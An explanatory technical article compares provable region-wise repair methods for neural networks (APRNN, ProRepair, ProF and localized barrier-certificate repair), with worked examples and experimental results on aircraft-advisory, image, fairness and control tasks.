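Repairing single points can fail on the inputs between them, as the one-input example network of Tao and colleagues shows. Suppose the output must stay between 0 and 0.4 for every input from 1.5 to 3, and an engineer repairs only the two ends of this range. The repaired network outputs 0.35 at 1.5 and 0.4 at 3, both within the limits, but 0.532 at 2. A hidden unit switches on at 2, so the output rises up to that point and then falls.

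If no unit switches inside a region, the network is linear there, and correct outputs at the corners guarantee correct outputs everywhere between them. APRNN therefore forces each unit to keep the same on/off state at all corners. In the example, it edits the first layer so that the unit switches on only at 3, the end of the range. It then edits the second layer, and the output rises in a straight line from 0.1 to 0.4.

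The computation this approach requires depends on the number of corners. Tao and colleagues rotated each of five foggy 8s to seven angles and required the network to classify every blend of its seven versions as an 8. Each region lies in a space of 784 pixels but has only seven corners, and APRNN finished the repair in 59 seconds. Accuracy on the same 8s at angles between those seven rose from 35.77% to 99.30%, with no loss of accuracy on clean digits.

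But most requirements describe a box, in which each of k inputs varies independently, and a box has 2ᵏ corners. With 16 varying inputs, it has 65,536. According to Ma and colleagues, APRNN's linear program for one such box has over a billion coefficients and takes more than 10,000 seconds and 200 gigabytes of memory to solve. If all 784 pixels vary, the box has 2⁷⁸⁴ corners, a number with 237 digits.

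### Verify, repair and split

ProRepair doesn't list corners. It applies linear bound propagation to the whole network instead of just the head, and repeats these steps:

1. For each region and each inequality in its output property, calculate a linear lower bound w · x + b that holds throughout the region. If the bound's minimum is at least zero, the inequality holds everywhere in the region. If this is true of every inequality in every region, return the network.
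2. In each remaining region, add up the bounds of the unproved inequalities and find the input where the sum is lowest. Run the real network on this input, and keep it if the output breaks the property.
3. From the second round on, cut each region that still has an unproved inequality in half.
4. Repair the inputs kept in step 2 with the point-wise algorithm, then go back to step 1.

Correcting one input can correct many, because the network is continuous and nearby inputs produce similar outputs. Dong, Wang and colleagues (2020) used this idea in an earlier method that verifies, splits and repairs, described in *Towards Repairing Neural Networks Correctly*. They argue that the failing inputs in a small region are very similar, so repairing one often repairs the rest. Across 587 repair tasks, the method's success rates ranged from 94.77% to 98.46%.

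Their method keeps a separate repaired network for each faulty region and uses a gate to send each input to the right network. ProRepair produces a single network, so correcting one region can break another. Step 1 therefore covers every region in every round, including those that passed before.

### A fault that appears only after splitting

The input with the lowest verified bound may still meet the requirement. Suppose a network computes 2·ReLU(x) − x, which equals |x|, and its output must be at least 0.5 for every x from −1 to 3. The network fails only when x is between −0.5 and 0.5. In the table, the verifier bounds the ReLU from below with a line of slope 1 whenever the unit is unstable.

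| Region | Lower bound on the output | Where the bound is lowest | True output there | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 to 3 | x | −1 | 1 | no failing input, so split |
| 1 to 3 | x | 1 | 1 | proved |
| −1 to 1 | x | −1 | 1 | no failing input, so split |
| −1 to 0 | −x | 0 | 0 | failing input found |
| 0 to 1 | x | 0 | 0 | failing input found |

Only after two cuts do the bounds lead to an input that really fails, and the point-wise algorithm then has something to correct.

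With several inputs, ProRepair also has to choose which one to cut. It gives input i the refine score

score(i) = (uᵢ − lᵢ) · Σ |wᵢ|,

where lᵢ and uᵢ are the ends of that input's range and the sum runs over the unproved inequalities. It cuts the range with the highest score. For example, suppose the first input has a range of width 4 and a coefficient of 0.5, and the second has a range of width 1 and a coefficient of −3. The scores are 2 and 3, so ProRepair cuts the second range even though it is narrower.

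The score is only a rule of thumb, because it measures how much the bounds change across the region rather than how much a cut will tighten them, but it works well in practice. With the refine score, ProRepair repaired all 36 aircraft networks, averaging 150 regions and 4.4 seconds. When Ma and colleagues always cut the widest range instead, it repaired 34, averaging 357.7 regions and 7.5 seconds.

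### What the proof covers and when the loop fails

Ma and colleagues prove that any network the loop returns satisfies the property on the whole region. Each cut keeps both halves, so the pieces always cover the original region, and the loop stops only when the linear bounds prove every inequality in every piece. The proof doesn't depend on how training found the new weights.

When repairing a whole region, unlike in point-wise repair, the guarantee comes from the bounds. If the bounds are too loose, the loop can reject a network that is already correct.

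The loop reports failure if a point-wise repair fails or if the number of regions exceeds 10,000. When every region remains unproved, each round doubles the number of regions, and 13 doublings nearly reach the limit. Thirteen rounds can split the range of each of five inputs two or three times, but with 160 inputs most ranges would never be split. The loop therefore needs nearly tight bounds from the start to succeed in high dimensions.

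### Advice for aircraft

Each ACAS Xu network receives the distance, two angles and two speeds that describe an encounter between aircraft. It scores five pieces of advice: "clear of conflict", weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. The system gives the advice with the lowest score. Ma and colleagues tried to repair 36 of these networks so that they obey Property 2, a rule for intruders that are far away and much slower than the system's own aircraft.

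ProRepair repaired all 36, in between 0.9 and 21 seconds each. APRNN repaired eight and took about 20 to 26 seconds for each success.

Linear bounds could not settle some hard cases, so Ma and colleagues supplemented ProRepair with a complete verifier, which always reaches a definite answer if it has enough time. This step is not in the published algorithm. They called the verifier when the number of regions reached 100, and again each time the number doubled. Four repairs ended with fewer than 100 regions, 24 with 101 to 142, five with 202 to 268, and three with 413 to 445. The counts cluster just above 100, 200 and 400, so the complete verifier probably finished most of the proofs.

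APRNN might have scored higher than eight if the ProRepair comparison had divided the inputs into smaller pieces. Tao and colleagues had already used APRNN to repair one of the same networks, N₂,₉, for five safety rules at once, including Property 2, over the entire valid input space. They divided the space into 27,600 pieces, and the repair took 102 seconds. The ProRepair comparison used just over 500 pieces, and APRNN failed to repair N₂,₉ for Property 2 alone. The two teams may also have used different versions of Property 2.

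Ma and colleagues write that "clear of conflict" must have the lowest score, so the system must give that advice. The original rule, as Dong and colleagues state it, is weaker and requires only that "clear of conflict" not have the highest score, so it cannot rank last. A network that meets the stricter version also meets the original, unless all five scores tie. The stricter version fits the standard form of an output property, but the original does not, because any of the other four scores may be the higher one. The stricter version also forbids turning advice that the original permits. An example elsewhere in the ProRepair paper reverses the inequalities and gives "clear of conflict" the highest score, so readers can only tell which version the experiments used by checking the published code.

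The wording matters because Ma and colleagues did not measure these networks' accuracy elsewhere, noting that the training and test data are not public. A network that always answered "clear of conflict" would satisfy the stricter rule but be useless for avoiding collisions, so the count of 36 doesn't show that the repaired networks still give good advice.

Either of two checks would have shown, without the original data, how much ProRepair changed the rest of the advice. Tao and colleagues sampled about 284 million states in which N₂,₉ obeyed its safety rules, and found that the network broke the rules in 0.60% of them after APRNN had repaired 24 small boxes. Dong and colleagues compared their repaired networks with the originals and found that they agreed 97.51% of the time.

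### Regions around images

Ma and colleagues also repaired networks on regions around misclassified training images. They let the first k non-zero pixel values vary and required the repaired network to classify every image in the resulting box correctly. On a scale from 0 to 1, each of these values could change by up to 0.1 for MNIST digits and by up to 2/255 for CIFAR-10 photographs and traffic signs.

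With 16 varying pixels, ProRepair completed all 20 digit repairs, each in less than a second. APRNN completed 18, took more than 12,000 seconds on average and lowered accuracy by as much as 20.13 points. The gap was much smaller with fewer than 10 varying pixels, where the largest accuracy losses were 0.41 points for ProRepair and 1.28 for APRNN. On CIFAR-10, APRNN completed 15 of 20 repairs with nine varying values and none with ten, while ProRepair completed all of them. When each repair had to cover 20 CIFAR-10 regions at once, APRNN failed every repair with six or more varying values, while ProRepair completed them all.

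Ma and colleagues then raised the number of varying values on CIFAR-10 to 160 and tried three verifiers. The table gives the number of successful repairs out of 50.

| Varying values | 20 | 40 | 60 | 80 | 100 | 120 | 140 | 160 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interval bounds | 49 | 46 | 39 | 22 | 11 | 6 | 1 | 0 |
| CROWN-Forward | 50 | 50 | 48 | 48 | 48 | 45 | 40 | 34 |
| auto-LiRPA, the usual choice | 50 | 50 | 49 | 49 | 48 | 48 | 41 | 41 |

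With auto-LiRPA, average accuracy after repair stayed between 76.25% and 76.28% at every region size, and a repair took about two seconds or less. The regions still cover only a small part of each CIFAR-10 image, since 160 values are about 5% of its 3,072.

The verifier limits what the loop can repair. Interval bounds give each unit only a lowest and a highest value and don't capture how the units depend on each other. In an example from Ma and colleagues' ProF paper, two hidden units can each reach 14, but not for the same input. The output is 1 minus a tenth of their sum. Interval bounds allow both units to reach 14 together, which gives a lowest output of −1.8, whereas the true lowest output is −0.6. Linear bounds capture some of these dependencies, which explains why the other two verifiers do much better.

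In a final test, ProRepair completed 49 of 50 repairs when all 784 pixels of an MNIST digit could vary by up to 0.001. This is a demanding test for the verifier, but the guarantee has little practical value. Standard MNIST images have 256 gray levels, about 0.004 apart, so the region contains no image in that format except the original.

### Repairing unfair decisions

ProF, by Ma and colleagues, applies region-wise repair to unfair decisions. They call a decision unfair if changing only protected attributes, such as gender, race or age, can change the network's output. The region around a person contains everyone who differs from that person only in those attributes. The network must produce the same output for everyone in the region, which may be yes or no.

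ProF uses interval bounds to compute a box that contains the features of everyone in the region. It then trains the extractor for 200 steps to shrink the box, because people with identical features must get identical answers.

A solver then looks for the smallest change to the last layer that makes the scores in each region either all non-negative or all negative. A plain list of inequalities can't express this choice, so a 0-or-1 variable for each region selects one of the two options. The new weights multiply features that can take many values, which would make the problem non-linear. ProF avoids this product with linear-programming duality, which replaces the search for the worst feature with an equivalent problem that doesn't contain the features.

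The tests used four datasets about income, reoffending, credit and bank marketing, with 100 people in each repair set. All figures are averages over nine combinations of dataset and protected attribute.

| Where unfairness was measured | Before | After ProF | Reduction with ProF | Reduction with the best rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repair set | 9.22% | 0% | 100% | 69.88% |
| Full dataset | 10.56% | 0.43% | 95.93% | 71.44% |
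| 100,000 random inputs | 4.79% | 0.33% | 93.16% | 72.67% |

Accuracy fell by 2.27 points on average, and a repair took about 18 seconds. When ProF handled two protected attributes at once, it still reduced unfairness by 92.97% on the full datasets and by 89.67% on random inputs, while accuracy fell by 2.90 points.

A network that gives everyone the same answer is perfectly fair by this definition. On the credit dataset, ProF removed all measured unfairness, and accuracy fell from 72.67% to 69.67%. About 70% of the applicants in that dataset are good risks, so a network that approved everyone would also be about 70% accurate. The share of applicants approved after repair would show whether the repaired network approves everyone.

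### Repairing a safety certificate

A proof can also fail without any change to the network, because the environment changes. Lv, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair*, study networks that control moving systems such as robots. A second network B, called a barrier certificate, proves that the controller is safe. It must meet three conditions:

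- B(x) ≤ 0 at every starting state
- B(x) > 0 at every unsafe state
- B(next state) ≤ λ · B(x) at every other state x, where λ is a constant between 0 and 1.

If B starts at or below zero, it therefore stays at or below zero, and the system never enters an unsafe state. A new obstacle adds unsafe states where B might not be positive, so the proof no longer holds.

Lv and colleagues draw a box around the obstacle and leave the controller and certificate unchanged outside it. Inside the box, they first keep the controller fixed and solve for new weights in the certificate's last layer. The features entering that layer are fixed, so the three conditions become linear inequalities in the weights. This stage can succeed only if the controller already avoids the obstacle, because an unsafe controller has no valid certificate. If this stage fails, a second stage adjusts the controller as well, and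 a third retrains both inside the box. A final check covers movements into and out of the box.

To prove the conditions for every state, they check a grid of states instead of repeatedly searching for failing inputs. For example, if the quantity being checked changes by at most 2 per unit of distance and no state is more than 0.01 from a grid point, a margin of 0.02 at every grid point proves the condition everywhere. This takes only one round, but the number of grid points grows exponentially with the number of state variables.

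The method succeeded on all four simulated control tasks, each with five new obstacles. Retraining from scratch finished within two hours only for the first obstacle on three of the tasks. Lv and colleagues report that their repair was 17.3 times faster on average in those three cases, with speed-ups of about 3.5, 22 and 26 times. After five obstacles, the controllers' average reward had fallen by 16.2%.

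A permanent repair also took less time than a run-time shield, which checks each action and overrides dangerous ones. Over 200 runs of one task with three obstacles, repair took 95.7 seconds and shielding took 573.2. Repairing only the certificate was never enough for the first obstacle on any task, but it usually was for later obstacles, where the repair could start from an already repaired certificate. Lv and colleagues suggest that editing only the last layer may be too restrictive for more complex systems, and they plan to extend the repair to several layers.
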